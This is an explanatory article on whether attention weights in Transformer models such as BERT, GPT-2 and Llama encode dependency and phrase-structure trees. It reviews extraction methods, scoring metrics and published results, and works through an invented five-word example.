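# Whether attention weights reveal hierarchical or syntactic structure in Transformers

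## Attention weights, sentence trees and the three claims at issue

A Transformer is a neural network that treats text or images as a sequence of small units, called tokens, and repeatedly updates its internal description of each token with information from the others. Nearly all large language models and many image models are Transformers. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every token in the input, and anyone with access to the model can print these weights as a table with one row and one column per token. Linguists usually use a tree to show which words in a sentence belong together. The question is whether these trees can be recovered from the tables of attention weights, and what it would mean if they could.

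The idea that attention weights reflect sentence structure dates back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the Transformer for machine translation. In an appendix, they printed a few attention patterns and remarked that many attention heads, the parallel units that each compute one table of attention weights, seemed to reflect the grammar and meaning of the sentence. They did not measure this, but later researchers did, and much of the disagreement since then has been about how to interpret the measurements.

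### How a Transformer computes attention weights

A token is a word or a piece of a word; in the examples here, every word is one token. At each layer, the model has a vector for each token, called its hidden state, which had 512 numbers in the 2017 model. An attention head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on *i*'s query and *j*'s key. Token *i* then receives *j*'s value in proportion to that weight.

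With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of K, the whole table of weights is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where *d* is the length of a query or key, 64 in the 2017 model. The product QKᵀ gives a raw score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, so typical scores grow with √d; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where the training signal nearly vanishes. The softmax then takes each row by itself, exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum. Every weight therefore lies between 0 and 1, and every row sums to 1. Only differences between scores matter: a token whose scaled score is 1.8 higher than another's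 gets about six times the weight.

The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. When researchers write that one word "attends to" another, they mean only that the corresponding weight Aᵢⱼ is large.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the 2017 model), each with its own matrices and therefore its own table of weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state it started from. It then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. From the second layer on, the hidden state at "dog" already contains some information from the surrounding words, which is one of several things a table of weights doesn't show.

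BERT, a 2018 Google model that became the standard subject for this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads in its base version. It therefore produces 144 tables of attention weights for every sentence, as Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues set out in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). A researcher who searches 144 tables for one that resembles a tree has a good chance of finding something, which matters when judging results on "the best head".

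BERT is an encoder, so each token can give weight to every earlier and later token. It is trained largely to guess masked words, which is easier with the context on both sides. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models are decoders. They learn to predict the next word, so they must not have access to it. A decoder sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights exactly 0. An English article comes before its noun, and a subject usually comes before its verb, so in a decoder "the" cannot give weight to its noun. Any trace of that link in the weights must be in the noun's row, as weight on "the".

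### Two kinds of tree

A constituent is a group of adjacent words that acts as a unit, such as a noun phrase. Constituents nest inside one another to form a tree. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) open their textbook chapter *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* with Groucho Marx's line about shooting an elephant in his pajamas. If "an elephant in my pajamas" is one constituent, the elephant is wearing the pajamas. If "in my pajamas" attaches to the shooting, Groucho is wearing them. The two readings have the same words in the same order but different trees.

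A dependency tree links each word to the word that governs it, called its head (unrelated to attention heads), rather than grouping words into phrases. The root, normally the main verb, has no head. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". Although it contains the string "the store was out of food", the sentence means that the chef was out of food. The tree captures this by linking "chef", not the nearer "store", to "was out of food". The example also suggests why a model trained only to predict words might pick up syntax. Because the chef is the one out of food, a next sentence in which the chef stocks up and returns to the restaurant is much more likely than one in which the chef finds no food and tries another store.

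Researchers score an extracted tree by comparing it with a gold tree from a treebank, a collection of sentences with their syntactic analysis. For English constituents, the usual source is the Penn Treebank. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the corpus, which contains more than 4.5 million words of American English, about 2.9 million of them with brackets marking the constituents. The Fidditch parser produced tree fragments, which human annotators joined and corrected.

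Universal Dependencies is the main resource for dependencies across languages. Its scheme has 17 parts of speech and 37 types of relation (*Counting trees*, 2025). The first release, in January 2015, had 10 treebanks in 10 languages. The November 2025 release had 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*), and the May 2026 release has about 2.3 million sentences (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

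Gold trees are partly a matter of convention. Universal Dependencies links content words directly to each other where it can, so in "slept in the garden" the word "garden" depends on "slept", and "in" depends on "garden". In the older Stanford Dependencies, which Clark and colleagues used for BERT, "garden" depends on "in", and "in" depends on "slept". Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Universal Dependencies v2* that many of their relations are technical devices for writing flat structures as a tree. In a personal name, for example, every later word attaches to the first because the scheme requires it. The Penn annotators had a notation for sentences in which two attachments mean the same thing: in "a boatload of warriors blown ashore", it makes no difference whether the boatload or the warriors were blown ashore. So when a model's tree disagrees with the gold tree,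 it may be wrong, or it may follow another convention. Clark and colleagues found an example of the latter in a BERT head that treats the possessive *'s* as the dependent, where the gold standard has the noun phrase that goes with it.

### The running example

The gold constituents of "the old dog chased cats", apart from the whole sentence and the single words, are {the old dog} and {chased cats}. Its gold dependencies, with each arrow running from a word to its head, are the→dog, old→dog, dog→chased and cats→chased. "Chased" is the root.

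The table below shows invented attention weights for the sentence. Each row shows how one word distributes its weight over the five columns.

| From \ to | the | old | dog | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | .10 | .20 | .60 | .10 | 0 |
| old | .10 | .10 | .70 | .10 | 0 |
| dog | .15 | .15 | .40 | .30 | 0 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | .20 | .30 | .50 |
| cats | 0 | 0 | .10 | .60 | .30 |

The zeros stand for very small weights, because a softmax without a mask never gives exactly 0. The table must come from an encoder, since "the" gives .60 to a later word. In a decoder, the first row would be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

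Both trees are more or less visible in the attention matrix. If we ignore each word's weight on itself and take the largest remaining weight in each row, we get the→dog, old→dog, dog→chased and cats→chased, which are all correct. We also get chased→cats, which is wrong and forms a loop with cats→chased, so any working method needs a way to choose the root. The phrases appear as blocks because at least .70 of each word's weight falls within that word's constituent.

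### Scoring an extracted tree

The unlabelled attachment score, or UAS, is the share of gold dependencies that the extracted tree recovers with the right direction. UUAS, the undirected version, ignores direction. Suppose a method links every word to the next word on its right. In the example it proposes the→old, old→dog, dog→chased and chased→cats. Two of the four gold dependencies are recovered with the right direction, so UAS is 50%. The last link joins the right pair in the wrong direction, so UUAS also counts it and is 75%. Because the same tree can get such different scores, comparing a UUAS from one paper with a UAS from another is not very informative. Clark and colleagues gave this warning about their own comparison of 77 UAS from BERT's attention with 80 UUAS from its hidden states.

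Scores for constituents go back to PARSEVAL, a 1991 standard. A proposed constituent counts as correct if it covers the same span of words as one in the gold tree and has the same label (*jp-evalb*, 2024). Attention weights don't include labels, so work on attention usually drops the label requirement. Precision P is the share of proposed constituents that are in the gold tree, and recall R is the share of gold constituents that were proposed. Bracketing F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R), which "gives equal importance to precision and recall" (Singh, 2024, *Natural Language Processing*).

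Many extraction methods cannot reach a perfect F1 on this example, however good the attention weights are, because they build binary trees, which split every group in two until only single words remain. A binary tree over five words always has three constituents between the single words and the whole sentence. The gold tree here has only two, because the Penn Treebank leaves the inside of a simple noun phrase flat. At best, a binary tree has the constituents {the old dog}, {old dog} and {chased cats}, which give a recall of 1, a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of .80. Counting the whole sentence as a constituent, as some evaluations do, would raise the same tree's F1 to .86.

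### Images

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a vector, adds information about its position and runs the same kind of attention layers, as Mondal and Jagtap (2026) describe in their review *In Transformer We Trust?*. Each patch has a row and a column in the table, as a word does. The patches that together show a dog correspond to a phrase, and those that show its head or leg correspond to a smaller phrase inside it. The analogy is loose because a patch, unlike a word, can contain parts of several things, such as a dog's ear and the hedge behind it. The patches that show a dog can also be separated by an object in front of it, such as a fence post, whereas a phrase is an unbroken run of words. Dependencies have no accepted counterpart in images, since there is no theory of which patch of an object governs the others. Research on images therefore focuses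 mainly on grouping.

### Three claims

Suppose that someone extracts a tree from a real model's attention and it agrees well with the gold tree. What has that person shown?

The statement that attention weights reveal a sentence's tree can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the structure is *recoverable*, meaning that some procedure applied to the weights returns all or part of the tree. A stronger claim is that attention yields the tree *better than a trivial rule* would, such as linking each word to its neighbour. The third claim, which most readers have in mind when they hear that a model "uses syntax", is that the model *relies* on the structure, so that its output would change or get worse if the weights stopped following the tree.

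A syntactic relation can be recoverable from BERT's attention even when attention does little better than a trivial rule. For each type of dependency, Clark and colleagues compared the best attention head with the best rule of the form "the syntactic head is always *k* words away". For determiners such as "the", the attention head was right 94.3% of the time and the rule 51.7%. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the attention head was right 70.4% of the time and the rule, which picks the next word to the right, 70.2%.

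Reliance does not follow from either of these, as the attention formula shows. Suppose a head produces the invented table above, with its four correct dependencies, but all five words have the same value vector *v*. The output for each word is the sum of its weights times *v*, and the weights sum to 1, so every word receives exactly *v*. Every word would still receive *v* if all the weights were .20. The tree can be recovered perfectly from this head's weights, but it makes no difference to what the model does. It would also make no difference if the matrix that combines the heads multiplied this head's output by zero.

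Real heads are seldom so extreme, but some come close. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separator that marks the end of a text segment. Clark and colleagues measured how strongly BERT's training loss responds to small changes in those weights and found that it hardly responds from layer 5 on, so even large weights can have little effect.

Mondal and Jagtap describe a broader challenge from experiments published by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace in 2019. For a range of language tasks, Jain and Wallace constructed alternative attention weights that emphasized quite different words but left the prediction almost unchanged. Their networks were mostly recurrent ones with a single attention layer, so the result does not carry over directly to a Transformer with 144 heads. But it does show that a large weight cannot be assumed to explain an output. A Transformer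 also has more room for redundancy. One head may track subjects faithfully while others supply the same information, in which case the model can work without that head.

Clark and colleagues accept this but argue that recovery is worth knowing about in its own right. If a head follows a syntactic relation without being taught syntax, they say, that is a finding about what the model has learned, even if the model does not always use that head in a given task. This defence is reasonable for a head that can be read directly, but weaker when the extraction method is itself trained on gold trees, as a probe is. Stanford NLP, writing about probes on hidden states, concedes that a probe cannot settle whether a model has learned a structure, only whether the model encodes it in a form that this probe can extract.

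To show that a model relies on a head, researchers have to disable the head or flatten its weights (an ablation) and measure what the model can no longer do. The results need not agree with the head's tree scores. A head that always attends to the previous word scores no better than a trivial rule, but the model may still depend on it heavily. A model might also rely on syntax stored in its hidden states, which attention weights would not show.

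## Reading word-to-word dependencies from attention heads

The simplest way to get dependencies out of a Transformer is to note, for each word in a sentence, which other word receives the most attention weight. Researchers did this with translation models in 2018, and with some adjustments they still do it with models such as Llama 3. None of the models in this section were trained on gold trees, unlike the ones that Vinit Ravishankar and colleagues tuned to follow trees in 2021. Several small choices in the procedure can change the score a good deal.

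### From a table of weights to a set of links

Treebanks annotate whole words, while most models split rarer words into pieces, so the researcher first has to merge the pieces. Clark and colleagues add up the weights *to* a word's pieces and average the weights *from* them. BERT split about 8% of the words in their data. Suppose a model splits "chased" in the running example into "chas" and "ed". If the weights from "cats" to the two pieces are .35 and .25, the weight from "cats" to "chased" is .60. If the weights from the two pieces to "dog" are .30 and .10, the weight from "chased" to "dog" is .20. The weights from each word still sum to 1. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) adds up the weights in both directions instead. This doesn't change which entry in each row is largest, but it gives split words extra influence when weights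 from different rows are compared.

The next step is to drop special tokens such as BERT's separator, which are not part of a dependency tree. Clark and colleagues found that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. However, a word with .97 of its attention weight on the separator still gets a "strongest link", chosen from the remaining .03.

The word that gives the weight can be read as either the dependent or the head of a dependency. Reading each row as a dependent pointing to its head suits trees better, because a word has only one head but can have several dependents. "Dog" has two dependents, "the" and "old", but its row has only one largest entry. For 13 of the 14 relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best results came from dependents pointing to heads. The exception was the object of a preposition.

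With the direction settled, the strongest-link method predicts that the head of word *i* is

head(*i*) = argmax Aᵢⱼ, over all *j* ≠ *i*

On the invented table, as before, this recovers all 4 gold dependencies, while the next-word rule recovers 2. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) has a variant that ignores direction and uses the larger of Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ. That variant would recover only 3 of the 4 here. The weight from "old" to "dog" (.70) is larger than the weight from "dog" to "chased" (.30), so "dog" would get "old" as its head.

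The strongest links need not form a tree, as the loop between "chased" and "cats" showed. The maximum spanning tree method instead finds the tree whose links have the largest total weight, usually with the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm from the 1960s. The algorithm first selects the strongest link for every word except the root. If these links contain no loop, they form the tree. Otherwise, the algorithm treats the loop as a single word, finds which of the loop's links it can drop with the least loss of weight, and repeats. With "chased" as the root, the example has no loop, and the four correct links add up to 2.20.

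The algorithm could also choose the root itself, but the best trees for different roots can have very close scores. Those rooted in "dog" and "cats" both score 2.10. The early studies therefore took the root from the gold tree, which makes the task somewhat easier.

Direction matters even more for spanning trees than for single links. Htut and colleagues describe a graph whose links run from the word that gives weight to the word that receives it, starting at the gold root, so a syntactic head has to give weight to its dependents. In the example, the best tree in this direction is the chain chased–the–old–dog plus the link chased–cats, with a total of 1.40. Only two of its four links join the right pairs of words. With the links reversed, the same table, algorithm and root give a perfect tree.

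### Whole trees from a single head

In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained seven models to translate English into Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. They used a vocabulary of 100,000 whole words, so they had no subword pieces to merge. Each model's encoder had 6 layers of 8 heads. From each of the 336 heads, they extracted spanning trees for 1,000 English sentences taken from news and Wikipedia.

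The best head, in the English–Chinese model, reached a UAS of 38.9, only slightly above the 35.1 scored by the right-branching baseline, which links every word to its right-hand neighbour. Random weights scored 10.1 and a supervised parser 88.2. In the other six models, the best head scored between 31.8 and 36.1, never more than a point above the right-branching baseline. Raganato and Tiedemann found that the high-scoring trees mostly linked each word to the next one, which explains why their scores were so close to that baseline. Some lower-scoring heads seemed to track longer dependencies.

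BERT did not do much better. Clark and colleagues' best single head reached 34.5 UAS on *Wall Street Journal* text, against 26.3 for the right-branching baseline. Htut and colleagues tested the large versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa, with 384 heads each, on the same 1,000 sentences that Raganato and Tiedemann used. The best spanning trees beat the right-branching baseline in most cases, but only slightly, even though the extraction method was given the gold root and the baseline was not. They concluded that these models have specialist heads for particular relations but no generalist head that parses whole sentences.

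The direction of the links can be only part of the explanation for this, because a later study, described below, combined one head for each direction and still got only 36.0 UAS from BERT.

One might also expect better models to have more readable attention. *More Room for Language* (Samuel, Charpentier and Wold, 2024) studied the effect of letting a model consult retrieved text during training, but it also scored all its models on several tests of syntax. The results for the models trained without retrieval are as follows.

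| Model | Trees from attention (UUAS) | Linear probe on hidden states (LAS) | Choosing the grammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased (110M parameters) | 45.1 | 82.0 | 85.6% |
| Their base model (98M) | 48.0 | 78.1 | 82.9% |
| Their small model (28M) | 49.7 | 71.2 | 78.6% |

LAS, the labelled attachment score, counts a dependency only if its label is also right. Among the three models, those better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences have less tree-like attention. This pattern does not hold in general, since an even smaller model with 9 million parameters scored only 45.5 on attention. But a low attention score is poor evidence that a model lacks syntax.

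### Heads that follow one relation

Heads score much better when they are evaluated on one kind of dependency at a time. The method is to take the strongest links from every head, score them separately for each relation, and report the best head. The table below compares Clark and colleagues' results for BERT-base with Htut and colleagues' results for BERT-large (uncased). The rule always picks the word *k* words away, using the *k* that scores best.

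| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Rule | BERT-large, best head | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Auxiliary | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The studies used different treebanks, and Htut and colleagues ignored direction, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the pattern is the same. Direct objects are the most impressive case, because articles and adjectives can come between a verb and its object, so no fixed distance works well. English adjectives usually stand right before their noun, so a head can't improve much on a fixed-distance rule.

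These specialized heads result from training. In a BERT-large with random weights, the best head for each relation in the table scored between 11% and 17%. More training does not necessarily make the heads more accurate. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer and on more text, and it does better on many language tasks. Yet its best head for determiners scored only 74.4%, and its best for objects 69.3%.

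Htut and colleagues also looked at versions of BERT fine-tuned on specific tasks. Fine-tuning on grammaticality judgements changed little. Fine-tuning on whether one sentence follows logically from another seemed to help with clauses, and accuracy on those that serve as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But all the percentages for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests there were only 27 such clauses. If so, the number correct rose from 13 to 17, and each figure comes from the best of 384 heads.

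More generally, the accuracies don't penalize a head for false links. The 86.8% for direct objects covers only the words that the gold tree marks as direct objects, but the same head also has a strongest link for every other word in the sentence. Someone without the gold tree would not know which links to trust. The head's weights contain a hint, since words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues suspect that this is how the head does nothing when its function does not apply. A method that drops the separator before reading the table loses this hint.

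### Combining heads

If the determiners are in one head and the objects in another, the obvious next step is to put the heads together. Clark and colleagues did this with a probe that learns how much to trust each head. For a word *j*, the probability that its syntactic head is word *i* is

p(*i* | *j*) ∝ exp( Σₖ wₖ Aᵢⱼᵏ + uₖ Aⱼᵢᵏ )

where *k* runs over BERT's 144 heads, and wₖ and uₖ are the trust placed in head *k* for each direction of attention. That makes 288 numbers to learn from gold trees. A second version lets the trust depend on the two words, which it represents by ready-made word vectors called GloVe. If the words are "the" and "cat", for instance, the probe can rely mostly on the determiner head.

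This second version reached the 77 UAS mentioned earlier. Because word vectors alone carry some information about which words go together, Clark and colleagues also trained a small network on GloVe vectors and word distances, and ran their probe on the attention of a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word and position vectors. With the pretrained BERT's attention, the probe did substantially better than both baselines. So the attention tables contain a lot of syntactic information, although extracting it took supervised training.

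Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, used gold trees only to choose heads. They had noticed that one relation is often spread over several heads. In BERT-base, one head links adjectives to nouns up to two words away, and another links them over longer distances, such as "stable" to "economy" in "a stable, green economy". For each relation and direction, they started with the most accurate head and went down the ranking, adding a head if averaging it in raised the accuracy, up to four in total. Average accuracy for non-clausal relations rose from 67.8% with one head to 74.1% with up to four, compared with 52.8% for a fixed-distance rule. Accuracy for links from verbs to their subjects rose from 62.7% to 76.0%.

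Some of these accuracies owe a little to changes in the gold standard. Limisiewicz and colleagues altered three of its conventions to suit BERT, for example by making "is" the root of "cat is an animal". Without the changes, the 76.0% for subjects would be 70.1%. They went back to the original annotation to score whole trees, which they built as follows:

1. For each relation and direction, average the tables of the chosen heads.
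2. Flip the dependent-to-head table so that it lines up with the head-to-dependent table, and combine the two with a geometric mean that gives more weight to the more accurate direction.
3. For each pair of words, keep the highest value found for any relation and remember which relation it was.
4. Fix the root from the gold tree.
5. Find the maximum spanning tree, and label each link with the relation remembered in step 3.

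The resulting trees scored 52.0 UAS and 21.7 LAS on the same 1,000 English sentences, with heads selected on other text. The right-branching baseline scored 35.5 UAS. This is good evidence for the second of the three claims, that attention yields better trees than a trivial rule does, and the method required no trained parser. Selecting the heads required annotated sentences, but the trees still scored 43.6 UAS with only 20 of them.

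However, nearly all of the improvement came from averaging a few heads rather than from using specialized ones. With one head per relation and direction, the UAS was only 37.4. When Limisiewicz and colleagues ignored relations and chose four heads for each direction, those eight heads reached 51.2. Separating the relations mainly provided the labels.

Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment with multilingual BERT in nine languages and compared each score with the higher of the left- and right-branching baselines. Scores were 6 to 16 points above the baseline in English, German, French, Czech, Finnish and Indonesian, and 3 points above it in Japanese. They were below it in Turkish (29.3 against 38.8) and Korean (28.8 against 49.3). Japanese, Turkish and Korean all put the verb last. The researchers suspect that the model had seen less text in these three languages, which is plausible,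 but they did not test it.

More recent work replaces the choice of heads with a statistical estimate. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, measure the mutual information between attention scores and dependency labels, that is, how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the label. For a score *a* and a label *l*, the standard definition is

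I(A; L) = Σₗ ∫ f(*a*, *l*) log [ f(*a*, *l*) / ( f(*a*) p(*l*) ) ] d*a*

The mutual information is zero if the attention scores have the same distribution for every label. The distributions *f* are unknown, so they have to be estimated. The accompanying code, *IPBP* by ChristLBUPT, first collects the attention scores, then estimates their density for each label and computes the mutual information. It uses kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump on every observed score and adds up the bumps to get a smooth curve. Finally, it turns the densities into posterior probabilities and extracts a labelled tree from them.

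Unlike the strongest-link method, a posterior accounts for how rare related pairs are. Suppose that in some head a score of about .6 is 40 times as common among determiners and their nouns as among unrelated words, but there are 100 times as many unrelated pairs as determiner-noun pairs. By Bayes' rule, a pair with that score is still 2.5 times as likely to be unrelated as to be a determiner and its noun. The strongest-link method would accept the pair if .6 were the largest value in the row.

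Liu and colleagues tested the method on several open-source language models and report that it performs well against a range of other methods. The comparison is fairly direct because their code can keep the same tree extraction and replace the mutual information with another method's output. Two of these other methods, Probeless and IoU, need no training, and two others train neural networks.

A "parameter-free" method still needs annotated sentences to estimate a density for each label. Mutual information also does not separate syntax from word order. The scores of a head that always favours the next word would be informative about English determiners, since the noun so often comes next. High mutual information therefore supports the claim that structure is recoverable, but the comparison with trivial rules is still needed.

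### What changes in a decoder

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, examined the decoder GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that they had parsed automatically. Rather than pick the strongest links, they measured what share of all the attention runs between words that are in a dependency:

alignment = Σ Aᵢⱼ · dep(*i*, *j*) / Σ Aᵢⱼ

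Here dep(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the two words are linked and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all pairs in all sentences. In the invented table, 3.20 of the 5 units of attention weight are between linked words, so the alignment is .64. Vig and Belinkov left out the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of the attention on average and more than 97% in some heads.

Alignment was highest in the middle layers. The early layers had many heads that depend only on position, and the deepest layers had links much longer than the typical dependency. But the best-aligned head, with a score of .42, gave its weight to the previous token. In the corpus, neighbouring tokens had a 42% chance of being in a dependency, so a head with no sensitivity to syntax would be expected to get the same score.

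Strongest links also have to be scored differently in a decoder, because the mask sets a dependent's weight on its syntactic head to 0 when the head comes later in the sentence. *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores direction and counts a pair as found if the later word's largest weight is on the earlier one. For BERT, it counts a pair if either word's largest weight is on the other.

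This means a BERT head can find a pair from either word, but a decoder head only from the later one. In "He sat on the chair", the word "chair" is linked to "sat", "on" and "the". A decoder head can find only one of these links, because only one word can be picked from the row for "chair". In BERT, "on" and "the" can also point forward to "chair", so one head could find all three. Reporting the best head for each relation reduces this limitation, because different heads can cover different relations, but it does not make the two metrics equivalent. Unlike the BERT formula, the decoder formula also does not exclude the word itself.

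Sashida and colleagues used this metric to compare single dependencies with paths of two. In Universal Dependencies, "chair" depends on "sat" through the relation *obl*, and "on" depends on "chair" through *case*, so the path *obl+case* connects "sat" to "on". When the phrase modifies a noun, the relation is *nmod* instead of *obl*. *Conj* links coordinated words, and *cc* attaches the "and" between them. Each score below is the share of pairs that the best head found in the training part of the English Web Treebank.

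| Model | obl | obl+case | nmod | nmod+case | conj | conj+cc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | .405 | .711 | .423 | .764 | .391 | .456 |
| Llama 3 8B | .311 | .695 | .451 | .829 | .479 | .519 |
| Qwen3-8B | .266 | .626 | .318 | .788 | .456 | .485 |
| BERT-large | .313 | .688 | .378 | .858 | .490 | .594 |

They examined nine such pairings. In the three decoders, the path always scored higher than the single dependency it starts with, though sometimes only slightly. In BERT-large, the path scored higher in seven of the nine.

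Sashida and colleagues take this as a sign that models follow two routes through a sentence, one along single dependencies and one along short paths. They also point to a simpler factor, distance. "On" is right next to "sat", while "chair" is three words away, and a decoder processing "on" does not yet have access to "chair". Distance doesn't fully explain the result, since the path still scores higher in Llama 3 8B after they exclude adjacent words (.488 against .314).

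The annotation scheme matters here too. In Stanford Dependencies, the link from "on" to "sat" is a single dependency. Clark and colleagues' best BERT-base head for that relation scored 66.7%, compared with 61.8% for the rule "the previous word". Because the same link can be a path of two in another scheme, a high score for it does not by itself show that the model prefers paths. Sashida and colleagues later flattened the attention in these heads, which tests more directly whether the model needs them.

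## Building phrase trees from attention

A table of attention weights has a cell for every pair of words, so a dependency can correspond to a single cell, but a phrase such as "the old dog" has no cell of its own. To find phrases, a researcher has to decide what counts as evidence that neighbouring words belong together, score that evidence, and search for the tree with the best score.

Words can be grouped into a phrase because they attend to the same tokens, which makes their rows of attention weights similar. In the invented table, "the" and "old" both put most of their weight on "dog". Words can also be grouped because their attention stays inside the phrase, as when "chased" puts .50 of its weight on "cats", which puts .60 back on "chased". A head can show one kind of evidence without the other. If every word attends only to the final full stop, all the rows are identical, but a phrase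 that leaves out the full stop has no attention inside it. If "chased" attended only to "cats" and "cats" only to "chased", all their attention would stay inside the phrase, but their rows would share no targets.

The search method matters because a sentence of five words has 14 possible binary trees, and one of 20 words has about 1.8 billion. Top-down splitting cuts the sentence in two at the most promising gap, then cuts each part the same way, and never revises a cut. A chart search called CKY uses dynamic programming to cover all the trees without listing them. It scores every pair of neighbouring words, uses those results to find the best tree for every run of three words, and continues with longer runs until it reaches the whole sentence. CKY always finds the best-scoring tree, but its running time grows with the cube of the sentence length.

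### Blocks of attention in translation models

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, trained six models to translate between English, French and German. Each encoder had 96 heads, and they inspected every head's attention weights for ten sentences per language pair. In about two thirds of the heads, they saw runs of neighbouring tokens that gave nearly all their weight to the same token. Each run appears as a short vertical bar on a plot, so they called it a baluster, after the posts of a staircase railing. Many balusters covered a phrase, and balusters of different lengths in different heads looked like short phrases nested in longer ones.

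Their procedure for turning balusters into trees is as follows:

1. In each row of each table, keep only the largest weight and set the rest to 0.
2. Treat every run of tokens with the same target as a candidate phrase. Its weight is the average weight that its tokens give to the target, added up over all heads that contain the run.
3. Rescale the weights so that candidates of each length have an average weight of 1. Otherwise short phrases, which are more frequent, would dominate.
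4. Run a chart search that gives every span a score s, based on the best way of splitting the span into a left part *L* and a right part *R*:

s(span) = max ½ [ m(*L*) + m(*R*) ], over all possible splits

Here m is the average of a part's own score and its rescaled weight, and single tokens start with a score of 1.

In the running example, "the", "old" and "dog" all have their largest weight on "dog", so {the old dog} is a candidate with a weight of (.60 + .70 + .40)/3 = .57. The table does not support {chased cats}, because the two words have their largest weights on each other rather than on a common word, so that phrase would have to come from another head.

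Mareček and Rosa built their trees from all 96 heads, without using annotated trees. They then compared their trees with the Stanford Parser's output on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament. Each language has two F1 scores because it was the source language of two models.

| Source language | Extracted trees | Balanced binary tree | Same method, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.6 and 32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
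| German | 42.6 and 43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| French | 41.9 and 44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

These scores are not comparable with the later ones in this section, because Mareček and Rosa counted an extracted phrase as correct if it did not cross any phrase boundary in the parser's tree, even if the tree did not contain that phrase. They also left out the right-branching baseline. This is a serious gap for English, since they attributed the lower English scores mostly to the parser's strongly right-branching trees.

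Some of the errors were obvious. One extracted tree grouped "have been damaged" correctly but did not join it to its subject, "their plants", until the root. Mareček and Rosa suspected that heads that didn't capture syntax were adding noise, so they built up smaller sets of heads, using the parser's trees for 100 sentences to decide which to add. The selected sets had 18 to 32 heads and raised F1 by 3 to 10 points. They warned that the gains were probably inflated, since the selection may have overfitted the evaluation data.

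### Splitting where neighbouring words differ most

Keeping only the largest weight in each row throws away most of the table. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, compared whole rows instead. For each pair of neighbouring words, they computed a distance

dᵢ = f(Aᵢ, Aᵢ₊₁)

where Aᵢ is the row of word *i*. For *f* they tried two standard distances between probability distributions. The Hellinger distance is √(½ Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)²), where *p* and *q* are the two rows. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far each row is from the average of the two. Both are zero for identical rows and largest for rows with no overlap. The tree then comes from top-down splitting: cut the sentence at the largest distance, and repeat within each part.

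A simpler distance with the same properties is half the summed absolute difference, ½ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ − Aᵢ₊₁,ⱼ|, which runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to work out by hand. For "dog" and "chased", it is ½ (.15 + .15 + .20 + 0 + .50) = .50. The four distances in the example are:

| Gap | Distance |
|---|---|
| the / old | .10 |
| old / dog | .30 |
| dog / chased | .50 |
| chased / cats | .30 |

The largest distance separates {the old dog} from {chased cats}. Within the first part, .30 is larger than .10, so the next cut comes before "dog". The result is ((the old) dog)(chased cats). The Hellinger distances (.10, .23, .65 and .22) give the same tree.

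This tree contains both gold phrases and one extra, {the old}. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is .80, the highest a binary tree can get here. The right-branching tree, (the (old (dog (chased cats)))), contains only one gold phrase, {chased cats}, so its precision is 1/3, its recall 1/2 and its F1 .40. Under Mareček and Rosa's looser rule, the extracted tree would score 1, because {the old} lies inside a gold phrase without crossing it. Most linguists would group "old dog" rather than "the old", but F1 would be the same for either grouping because the gold tree leaves the noun phrase flat.

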